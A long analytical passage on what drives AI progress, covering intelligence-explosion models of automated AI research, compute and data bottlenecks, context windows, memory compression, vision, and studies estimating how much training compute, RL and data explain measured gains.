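Feedback below the threshold can still double the speed of progress. If the product stays at 0.56 and staff and compute keep growing as before, efficiency eventually grows 1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback. Efficiency growth would slow again if staff and compute stopped growing. Even Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift doesn't clearly meet the condition, because it comes to about 10% per point when spread over the 24 ECI points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

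### The case for an explosion in software alone

The loop could become much stronger if AI did all of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that years of progress might then take months or less, without any new hardware. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and an agent uses around 500,000 to do a day of a researcher's work. That would be enough for 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level models needed no more compute to run than today's.

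Doubling efficiency would double this workforce, so the last two factors in the condition would multiply to 1 and only the return to research would matter. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of this return between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. With average values, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. However, the 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1, where progress would gradually slow even with a fully automated workforce.

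AI-driven research might accelerate itself before AI can do every research task. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes how efficiently AI does the research tasks it can do from how many of them it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only the range of tasks grows, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more of them. Both must therefore improve fast enough, and Tadepalli estimates a return for each that has to exceed 1.

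The return for range is 3.45, based on METR's time horizons. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, if METR's tasks are representative of research. The return for cost is only 1.07, because each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient while research staff has grown 2.4-fold. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across plausible values, 49% of the simulations produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

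### Compute for experiments

Twenty million researchers would achieve little if most of them were waiting for compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether research labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek up to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If compute stays fixed, extra labour can keep raising output when the elasticity is above 1, but output reaches a limit when it is below 1.

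Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggested that labour and compute were good substitutes. But frontier models were also growing, which made an experiment near the size of the latest model more expensive. When they counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10, effectively zero. In that case, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is implausible.

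The data are not enough to show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, which fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

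One reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can do a thousand times as many. But this gain happens only once, and the ceiling remains unless AI keeps getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve such predictions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could test for the bottleneck directly by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute, though they acknowledge this would be expensive.

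### Ideas that get harder to find

The return to research already reflects how quickly ideas have become harder to find. The loop would be harder to sustain if AI agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but more hours or more robots don't help it reach the high ones.

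METR (2026) looked for this pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each further 1% gain in speed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents found their first improvements cheaply but roughly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is general, though, 20 million copies of a model could be worth much less than 20 million researchers, because the copies would all be finding the same easy improvements. Each new model might find harder ones and bring another burst of progress.

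### Data and human judgement

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. AI research is better placed than most fields to advance without more of this text, because agents can learn from the results of their own experiments. Epoch AI's essay suggests that better training environments might drive an explosion without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text improves models only once, but that AI might help the supply of post-training data keep growing.

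Human judgement limits progress if AI can't do some essential part of research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine AI's effect on a field: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks and research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold. Tadepalli's model instead assumes that some tasks can partly make up for others. With the model's central value for how far they can do so, the ceiling is about 370 times the original output.

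People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that the human share of research will keep shrinking as models take on longer tasks. But most of METR's tasks don't test judgement, so models' time horizons on them could grow quickly without much reducing the part of research that depends on human judgement.

### Improvements that need larger training runs

Some methods give large gains only when developers also train with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

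C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until T grows.

Past gains may have depended on scale because developers expected more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. If compute stopped growing, automated researchers could look for methods that work well in small runs. Epoch AI's essay casts doubt on this possibility, since people would probably have found such methods already if it were easy. It argues that compute will be a strong bottleneck, but still gives about a 15% chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in a year.

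Development time is also a limit, because training runs can take three months or more. In Burtsev's model, if each development cycle multiplies a gain by 1.5, six-month cycles multiply it by at most 2.25 a year. Three-month cycles would raise that maximum to about 5. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that capability can approach infinity by a fixed date, as some models predict, only if the time per cycle shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential if cycle times don't shrink that far.

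In August 2025, before the recent acceleration, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported forecasts of the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast for two years before 2029. The median was 20% among eight experts and 8% among ten people with strong forecasting records.

### Temporary spurts

AI is likely to help with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose AI can speed up only one component, which takes up half of a 100-hour training run. Making this component twice as fast cuts the run to 75 hours, and making it ten times as fast cuts it to 55, but no improvement can bring it below 50. Each further improvement saves less time, even though the early gains look like the start of an acceleration.

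A component can also be close to its own limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double in speed. Similarly, in Burtsev's model, self-amplifying progress ends as a research approach nears its limits, although a major new idea could restart it. Genewein and colleagues also expect that obstacles would eventually turn explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but say that nobody knows when.

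### Acceleration in tasks that are easy to verify

AI research can accelerate itself using only the abilities that make AI training more efficient. Many of these are easy to test, because a program can measure whether a model trains faster or scores higher. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Their condition for algorithms to accelerate themselves includes only the narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities would accelerate too if gains in training efficiency kept improving them at the same rate, but a lack of suitable training data could prevent that.

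A narrow acceleration would probably also cover mathematics and much of programming. OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 and METR's finding that models remain weaker at judgement are signs of this pattern. Biology also depends on slow and expensive experiments. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the acceleration might not stay narrow, because a system good only at improving algorithms could discover a way for models to learn new kinds of work from very few examples.

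### Revenue and chips

All of this assumes a fixed amount of compute. But more capable models bring in more money, which companies can spend on chips for training, experiments and running agents. Cunningham and colleagues add these effects to the strength of the research loop. For progress to accelerate, the total has to exceed 1, which could happen even if software alone would not be enough.

By a rough calculation, the effect could be large. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the leading ECI score has risen about 14 points a year. If better models explained all of that revenue growth, each point would raise revenue by about 8%. If training compute then grew in step with revenue, this would contribute 0.08 × 6.5 ≈ 0.5. Adding the 0.56 from the research loop would bring the total to just above 1. Both contributions are probably overestimates, the 0.5 because new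 customers and products also raise revenue, and the 0.56 because the survey behind it probably overstated the uplift.

This loop is also much slower than one in software, because companies have to order chips, build data centres and find electricity. Investors can speed it up by paying for compute before the revenue arrives, and they already fund most of the companies' spending. Local opposition can slow it down, and led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

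## How the four pathways depend on one another

The four pathways affect one another directly, as well as through the revenue from better models that pays for more computing power. A model can learn from a day-long task only if its context and memory can hold the record of it. Agents' work also produces training data for the next model. Two improvements can therefore have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

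### A failing training job, from morning to evening

Suppose a company's training job always crashes after about 14 hours, and an engineer asks an agent to find the cause by the end of the day. The logs come to 40 million tokens and the code to 3 million. A monitoring page shows the loss curve as an image.

The logs are 40 times too long for a 1-million-token context window, so the agent writes a command that extracts each machine's last lines before the crash. These lines all show that the loss became infinite. This step depends on the agentic pathway, because without it the model could only tell the engineer what to search for.

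The agent then looks at the loss curve, which requires vision. The curve has a small spike every 2,000 steps, and the spikes grow until one ends the run. A text-only agent could find the same pattern if the logs recorded the loss at every step, but it would miss the pattern if the plot were the only record.

By mid-afternoon, the agent has tested five explanations with a 40-minute run each, and its transcript no longer fits in the context window. A summary now has to record which explanations the tests ruled out, or the agent may spend another 40 minutes retesting one of them.

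The job also saves its state every 2,000 steps, so the agent reads the code that saves it. That code rounds some very small numbers to zero. In another file, the optimiser divides by those numbers plus a tiny constant, which makes the next update far too large. Neither file looks wrong by itself, so the agent needs both in context, along with the settings that connect them, about 200,000 tokens in all. With a 32,000-token window, it would have to read them in pieces and might never compare the right lines.

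The fix lets the company finish training its next model, which is a small case of recursive self-improvement. The company can also turn the bug into a training task and the day's log into training data. The agent can finish its own work without any of this, but its successor may do the same job faster.

Code can also replace vision in some real tests. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) compares OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, with and without direct access to images. Without access, scores fell modestly or not at all on two benchmarks, but dropped sharply on two others that depend more on visual detail. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026), a GPT-6 Astra agent drew pictures by writing code. It passed 83.0% of checks on the structure of its drawings when it couldn't see them, and 85.6% when it could.

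### Context limits the length of a rollout

An RL rollout has to fit in the context window unless the harness compacts it. Developers may set a lower limit in training because each task needs several rollouts. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), training rollouts stop at 65,536 tokens or 60 turns to limit the cost, while the agent gets 131,072 tokens and 150 turns in the final test. The agent therefore never practises a task that takes more than 60 turns.

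In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a second stage of RL doubled the limits on context length and number of turns. The success rate rose from 35.7% to 39.0% on one set of tasks, fell from 36.5% to 35.0% on another, and rose slightly from 31.2% to 31.7% on a third. Even the gain on the first set may not come from longer rollouts, since the second stage also added more training and the final model was tested with a longer context window.

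The verifier can run out of context as well. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), a model that scores coding attempts can't give a valid score to an attempt longer than its context window, so long solutions are excluded even when they are correct. Raising the window from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens substantially improved the results.

### Text stored as images

A vision model can fit more text into its context if the harness turns the text into images, because one image token can cover several words. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) tested this by having a model transcribe 100 English pages, each from 100 or 64 image tokens. The table shows the model's accuracy, with the number of text tokens per image token in brackets.

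| Text tokens on the page | From 100 image tokens | From 64 image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 98.5% (6.7) | 96.5% (10.5) |
| 900–1,000 | 96.8% (9.7) | 85.9% (15.1) |
| 1,200–1,300 | 87.1% (12.6) | 59.1% (19.7) |

Accuracy stays near 97% up to roughly tenfold compression and then falls quickly, though the last row covers only four pages. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) describes a similar limit in a longer example, using a mode with 256 image tokens. The transcript was almost perfect at 2,500 text tokens, but the model invented half a sentence at 3,000 and produced no meaningful text beyond 8,500.

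Transcribing a page is easier than answering questions about it. In *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, Ge (2026) gave five models the same documents as text and as images. With images, the four general-purpose models stayed within a few points of their accuracy on text only at 1.13- to 1.97-fold compression. They also wrote 1.5 to 3.5 times as many tokens, mostly reasoning, when they read images.

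The extra reasoning can cost more than the compression saves. At 1.78-fold compression, a 6,000-token article takes about 3,370 image tokens, saving 2,630. Suppose the model needs 300 output tokens to answer from text and 2.06 times as many, 618, to answer from the image. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the additional 318 cost as much as 1,590 input tokens, so the image is cheaper. For a harder question that takes 600 output tokens from text, the additional 636 cost as much as 3,180 input tokens, so the image is more expensive.

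Ge measured those ratios for Kimi-K3. On this test, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were cheaper to run with images, while Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash were more expensive. The results on longer inputs also depended on the model. With 128,000 tokens of text, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 90.7% when it read images, while Kimi-K3's fell from 96.0% to 77.7%.

Qwen could transcribe 98.7% of the words in the images it was reasoning about, so illegible text doesn't explain the extra reasoning. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) likewise finds that models recognise more of the text in an image than they can use, and that the gap closes when the relevant evidence is put into words. Text can also be compressed more efficiently without images. *Context Cascade Compression* (2025) converts text directly into learned vectors and recovers it with 98.4% precision at nearly twentyfold compression, compared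 with 59.1% for DeepSeek-OCR. The advantage of images is that existing vision models can read them.

Coding agents can use fewer prompt tokens when they read code as images, but the savings are limited. In *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3.5-based agent on 100 repair tasks. With code as text, it solved 72% and used 2.91 million prompt tokens per task. With code as images, it solved 69% to 73%, depending on the compression, and used 1.47 to 2.43 million. The agent attempted each task only once per setting, so the differences in accuracy mean little. More than half of its actions ran tests, and images don't produce savings on those actions.

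### Learning what to remember

Developers can use RL to improve an agent's memory by treating a summary as one more action. Li and colleagues apply the reward for finishing the task to the summary's tokens as well as to the commands, so nobody has to score the summary separately. After ordinary RL, compaction had made GLM-4.7-Flash perform worse. When the model also trained with compaction, it solved 56.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 48.2% without that training. The larger GLM-4.5-Air solved 66.4%, compared with 62.5%.

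The models could have improved by learning to write better summaries or merely by learning to work from them. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues trained versions in which the updates skipped the summary tokens. These versions solved 54.5% and 64.5% on SWE-bench, so most of the gain there came from practice at working from summaries. On Terminal-Bench, learning to write summaries added another 7.8 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger one. Summaries grew longer and more detailed when the updates included their tokens, and shorter when the updates skipped them.

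This method triggers a summary at a fixed limit. *Context as a Tool* (2025) lets the agent choose when to summarise, but trains it to do so by imitating work logs with summarising actions added.

*AgentOCR* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used RL to teach an agent a related decision. The agent sees its history as an image and chooses how much to shrink it at each step. Successful rollouts earned a bonus for stronger compression. When the bonus applied in every training iteration, a 3-billion-parameter model compressed its history almost fivefold on average and succeeded on 45.3% of simulated household tasks. When the bonus applied in every fifth iteration, average compression was 1.28-fold and the success rate was 78.2%, about the same as when the agent could not choose how much to compress. RL can teach an agent to manage its memory, but a badly designed reward can teach it to discard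 information it needs.

### Work logs and tools for the next model

Agents produce a record of commands, results and mistakes that other models can learn from. *SUMONE* (2026) describes a summariser that trains on raw work logs by reconstructing masked parts, without human labels or further runs of the agent. Using its summaries instead of a growing transcript cut the cost of tasks by 70% and lowered performance by 0.04. Li and colleagues also used work logs before starting RL, fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air on logs from the stronger GLM-4.7, which is distillation rather than self-improvement.

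Models also make the tools that produce training data. DeepSeek-OCR can convert more than 200,000 pages a day into training text on a single graphics processor, according to Wei and colleagues. In the Agent World Model experiment, GPT-5 wrote simulated applications, and training on them improved smaller agents. But the experiment didn't vary the skill of the model that wrote the applications. To measure how much a better coding agent helps, researchers could have a weaker and a stronger agent each write a set of applications, train a copy of the same model on each set, and compare the copies.

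### Why the order changes the credit

Suppose a model scores 20 on a test of long tasks, 25 with a longer context, 40 with agent training, and 60 with both. If the developer extends the context first, the longer context seems to add 5 points and agent training 35. If agent training comes first, each seems to add 20. The final model is the same in both cases, but the longer context seems to contribute four times as much in the second.

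Averaging the two orders gives 12.5 points for context and 27.5 for agent training, which add up to the total gain of 40. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It splits equally between the two improvements the 15 points that appear only when both are present (60 − 25 − 40 + 20). This is a reasonable convention, but the experiment doesn't determine how to divide those points.

A pathway adds less when another can replace it. If an agent can use code to read the numbers behind a curve, vision adds less to it than to a model without tools. A full comparison of all four pathways would need 16 versions of the model, one for each combination. The pathways could be added in 24 different orders, and a company's releases show only one of them.

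### Experiments that vary two pathways

Few public experiments seem to report all four combinations of two pathways, and the clearest examples use open models well behind the frontier. *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the invented example. The researchers extended the context of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which had a window of only 4,000 tokens, and fine-tuned it on worked solutions of up to 16,000 tokens. This fine-tuning is imitation rather than agent training, but the credit each change receives depends on their order in the same way.

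The table also includes results from Li and colleagues, who didn't set out to measure this interaction, and from Feng and colleagues. All scores are percentages.

| Change A, change B and test | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context, reasoning fine-tuning; AIME (Yang and colleagues) | 8.4 | 3.8 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Longer context, RL; SWE-bench Verified (Li and colleagues) | 57.8 | 59.5 | 58.3 | 64.0 |
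| Longer context, RL; Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Li and colleagues) | 18.0 | 20.6 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
| History as images, RL; ALFWorld (Feng and colleagues) | 31.3 | 25.3 | 81.8 | 81.2 |

In the first row, extending the context lowers the score by almost 5 points if it comes first and raises it by almost 12 if it comes last. Its average contribution of 3.5 points describes neither case. Yang and colleagues saw the same reversal in Llama-3-8B on easier problems. Changing the position encoding probably disrupts the model at first, and the model benefits only once it has long solutions to learn from.

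The evidence for RL is weaker. On SWE-bench, a longer context and RL together added 4 points more than the sum of their separate gains, but scores varied by up to about 2 points between runs. On Terminal-Bench, together they added 4.1 points, less than the 4.8-point sum of their separate gains. That difference is well within the variation between runs.

In the last row, the agent scored 6 points lower before RL when its history was stored as images instead of text, but less than 1 point lower after RL. Using images also halved the tokens per step. The agent seems to have learned to read its visual history through RL. But the text and image versions started from different base models, and in the smaller pair the gap grew from 0.1 points before RL to 1.7 after.

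*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the value of managing context depends on both the window size and the model's ability, so it varies the window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens across three model sizes. A result from one model and window size may not hold for others.

### When a longer history makes an agent worse

Pathways can also interfere with one another. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models reason for less time and become less accurate when irrelevant text fills their context. Fine-tuning made the length of their reasoning more stable, but they still did worse on mathematics problems with the extra text than on the same problems without it.

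An agent's own history can have a similar effect. *Agent-R1* (2025) compares three kinds of memory under the same RL procedure. A small model learned best when it saw only recent steps, and less well with its full history or summaries. The test used school mathematics problems, where old steps rarely matter. But in the failing training job, an agent that saw only recent steps would forget which explanations it had already ruled out.

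Replacing an agent's history with summaries can hurt its performance even when the agent can look everything up again. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents worked with simulated apps that they could query at any time. Their success rate still fell as the context budget shrank and the harness replaced the history more often, and it fell most on long tasks.

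A memory failure during training is harder to notice. *T1* (2026) describes an RL run in which the requested summaries didn't fit the context budget, so 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The agents kept only a fragment of their history and repeated finished work, and the average rollout grew from 22 turns to 30. The run still produced rollouts and rewards as usual. A developer who saw only the rising number of turns might have mistaken it for more thorough work, or penalized long rollouts without fixing the summaries.

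## How much of the measured progress each source explains

Because the pathways affect one another, nobody can divide the credit for progress exactly. Researchers can still examine when progress sped up, how closely it follows training compute, and how much compute a given score requires. Most of this evidence comes from already released models, so it is weaker than a controlled experiment. The evidence suggests that training compute explains most of the difference between the best ordinary models up to early 2025, and that reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning together explain much of the acceleration since 2024.

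### When progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, going from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also says that scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated acceleration in the ECI, so ordinary models must account for part of it. The best score rose only from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 127.3 (GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024) before Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 132.3 in May. The uncertainty range for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 125.2 to 134.0, covers that whole rise. One strong model after a year of little progress can easily shift the estimated date of an acceleration.

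In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the acceleration more carefully by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index built on WeirdML. The simplest curve was a single straight line, and the steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Because flexible curves can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured how well it predicted the next six months, and repeated this with later cutoffs.

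The pair of lines predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test is good evidence that progress sped up, but not of the exact shape of the acceleration. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML, which allows five attempts and no outside tools.

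Progress may have sped up again since then. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart and colleagues. It is 24 points higher than GPT-5's score from 15 months earlier, a gain of about 19 points a year.

### Why reasoning models don't isolate RL

Heavier RL, longer reasoning and more inference compute arrived together in reasoning models. RL rewards correct answers, and models often get more answers right when they reason for longer, so training tends to lengthen the reasoning, which uses more compute. Comparing released models can't separate the effects of the three because a reasoning model usually has all of them.

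A company could separate the effects of RL and inference compute by testing one model before and after RL, with the same range of token limits each time. If the trained model did much better even with short answers, RL would have done more than lengthen its reasoning. If the untrained model caught up when given more tokens or attempts, inference compute would explain much of the improvement.

Epoch AI reports that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 for non-reasoning models. The gap probably overstates the combined effect of the changes that came with reasoning models, because once those models did better, companies had less reason to put their best work into ordinary ones. Without reasoning models, progress would probably have been faster than 6 points a year.

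### How much training compute explains

The strongest case for training compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the researchers fitted

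ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The period term covers improvements that all developers shared, the developer term covers a company's own methods, and the remainder is particular to each model. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79 ≈ 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

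The best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last period, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. This is a rise of 2.5 on the formula's logarithmic scale. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which by itself predicts a rise of 2.9. Shared improvements add 0.7 and the difference between the two companies adds 0.3. The change in the remainder subtracts 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less compute-efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's. Mertens and colleagues conclude that training compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier.

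Compute matters much less across all 809 models. It explains 32% of the variation in their scores, while 47% is particular to individual models. Even within one company, some models use compute about 41 times as efficiently as others.

The frontier result also depends on compute having the same effect at every scale. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute added 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, the growth in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5, or two-thirds. The lower figure is uncertain too, because it comes from only 61 models, but it is a reason to treat 80% to 90% as a high estimate.

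The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates, but the main pattern remained when the researchers left these models out. More importantly, the study excludes reasoning models because the researchers had no data on their inference compute. When they added the ten reasoning models they had found, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute was still the largest factor.

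### What pretraining compute predicts

Post-training can change a model a lot, so a developer might want to know how good a base model could become. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this from thousands of open models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they looked for the score that 98% of models stay below after post-training. They then checked whether this ceiling still held for models released in the following months.

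The ceiling on scores held on four of six benchmarks, with between 96% and 100% of the later models below it. In mathematics, the ceiling kept rising. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the ceiling rose from 3% to 94% on a set of hard mathematics problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These comparisons don't hold compute equal, because newer models of the same size may have trained on far more data.

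Base models show a similar difference, already scoring close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction following. Pretraining therefore seems to determine most of what a model knows, while post-training has much more effect on how well it reasons. This fits the timing evidence, since two of the measures on which progress sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming.

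### One base model, 18 months of progress

Kourabi and Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. By their account, post-training and RL alone drove the gains in OpenAI's models for 18 months. GPT-4o scored 128.3 on the ECI in May 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. If the report is right, OpenAI gained almost 22 points without pretraining a new model. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each doubling of training compute adds 4.5 points. At that rate, a gain of this size would take about 28 times the compute.

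GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model, used more training compute than any other model in Mertens and colleagues' comparison of the frontier. But it scored 137.2 on the ECI in February 2025, about 5 points less than o1 had scored two months earlier. A study that leaves out o1 will find that the frontier depends on scale.

OpenAI's experience may not be typical. Kourabi and Patel say Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining runs over the same period. Their claim about GPT-4o is also an outside report, not a disclosure by OpenAI.

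These findings can all be true because they come from different comparisons. Mertens and colleagues leave out the models with the most RL and compare models whose pretraining compute differs by a factor of thousands. Kourabi and Patel describe models that share their pretraining, so pretraining compute can't explain the differences between them.

The word "compute" is also confusing because RL uses compute too. Part of the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 may therefore come from more compute at a different stage of training. Estimating that part would require figures that companies mostly keep private. Kourabi and Patel put post-training at around 5% of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models and probably less for Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. Cursor, by contrast, used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than had been used to pretrain its base model.

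Better methods may themselves depend on compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that only compute for experiments limits new methods. In its model, halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons. As a partial check, the paper compares language models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since methods hardly vary within each family. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons within families, which is consistent with the paper's model but doesn't test the assumption about experiments.

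Their model also assumes that time horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, but Kinniment and colleagues now estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, about half the original estimate of seven. Epoch AI notes in its essay on software progress that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Something other than larger training runs must have contributed, most likely RL and better data.

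### Why efficiency estimates disagree

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that pretraining efficiency roughly tripled every year between 2012 and 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16- to 60-fold progress a year for 2023 to 2025. Both ends of that range come from the same data. The lower figure is the median of the trends at different score levels, and the higher one is a weighted average.

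MIRI's figures are higher partly because they measure how little compute a developer needs to match a score that another model has already reached. Matching a score is much easier than reaching a new one, since the developer can train on the stronger model's outputs. For example, DistilBERT, a 2019 model, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT while using 3% of its training compute. An estimate that leaves out BERT's training compute would show a 33-fold gain in efficiency, although training both models took more compute than training BERT alone.

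Trends based on a few models can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, training would become about 244 million (5¹²) times as efficient in a year. Some estimates avoid such results by fitting one formula to many models, but they often assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency differed by up to 61-fold between developers.

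Researchers also commonly assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, such a method shifts the line without changing its slope. Ho and colleagues assume this in their main estimate, but point out that a method could instead make the line steeper, so that larger runs gain more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had judged this effect negligible.

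### Two changes that matter more at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various improvements. Most of the changes, such as better normalisation and position encodings, improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement.

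The switch to the transformer was the exception. Its advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower level, and extrapolating to 2023 training runs gives an advantage of 352-fold.

The other change whose benefit grew with scale came in 2022, when DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase data and model size equally as compute grows. An earlier rule had put too much of the compute into model size, which wasted more compute in larger runs. Correcting it was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023, and all the other changes together contributed another factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and by that measure the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

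When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

Cunningham and colleagues consider these results conclusive evidence that efficiency gains have depended on scale. Epoch AI's essay is rightly more cautious. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude of compute. The total is also smaller than the 22,000-fold gain in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by a factor of 6.5. Better data may explain some of that gap, since the experiments didn't vary the data. They also didn't cover RL or anything else introduced after 2023.

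### The case for data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge admits that this evidence is informal and suggests training old and new model designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from.

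Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest compute budget, replacing the oldest data with the newest improved results as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, while replacing the oldest recipe with the newest matched a 3.7-fold increase.

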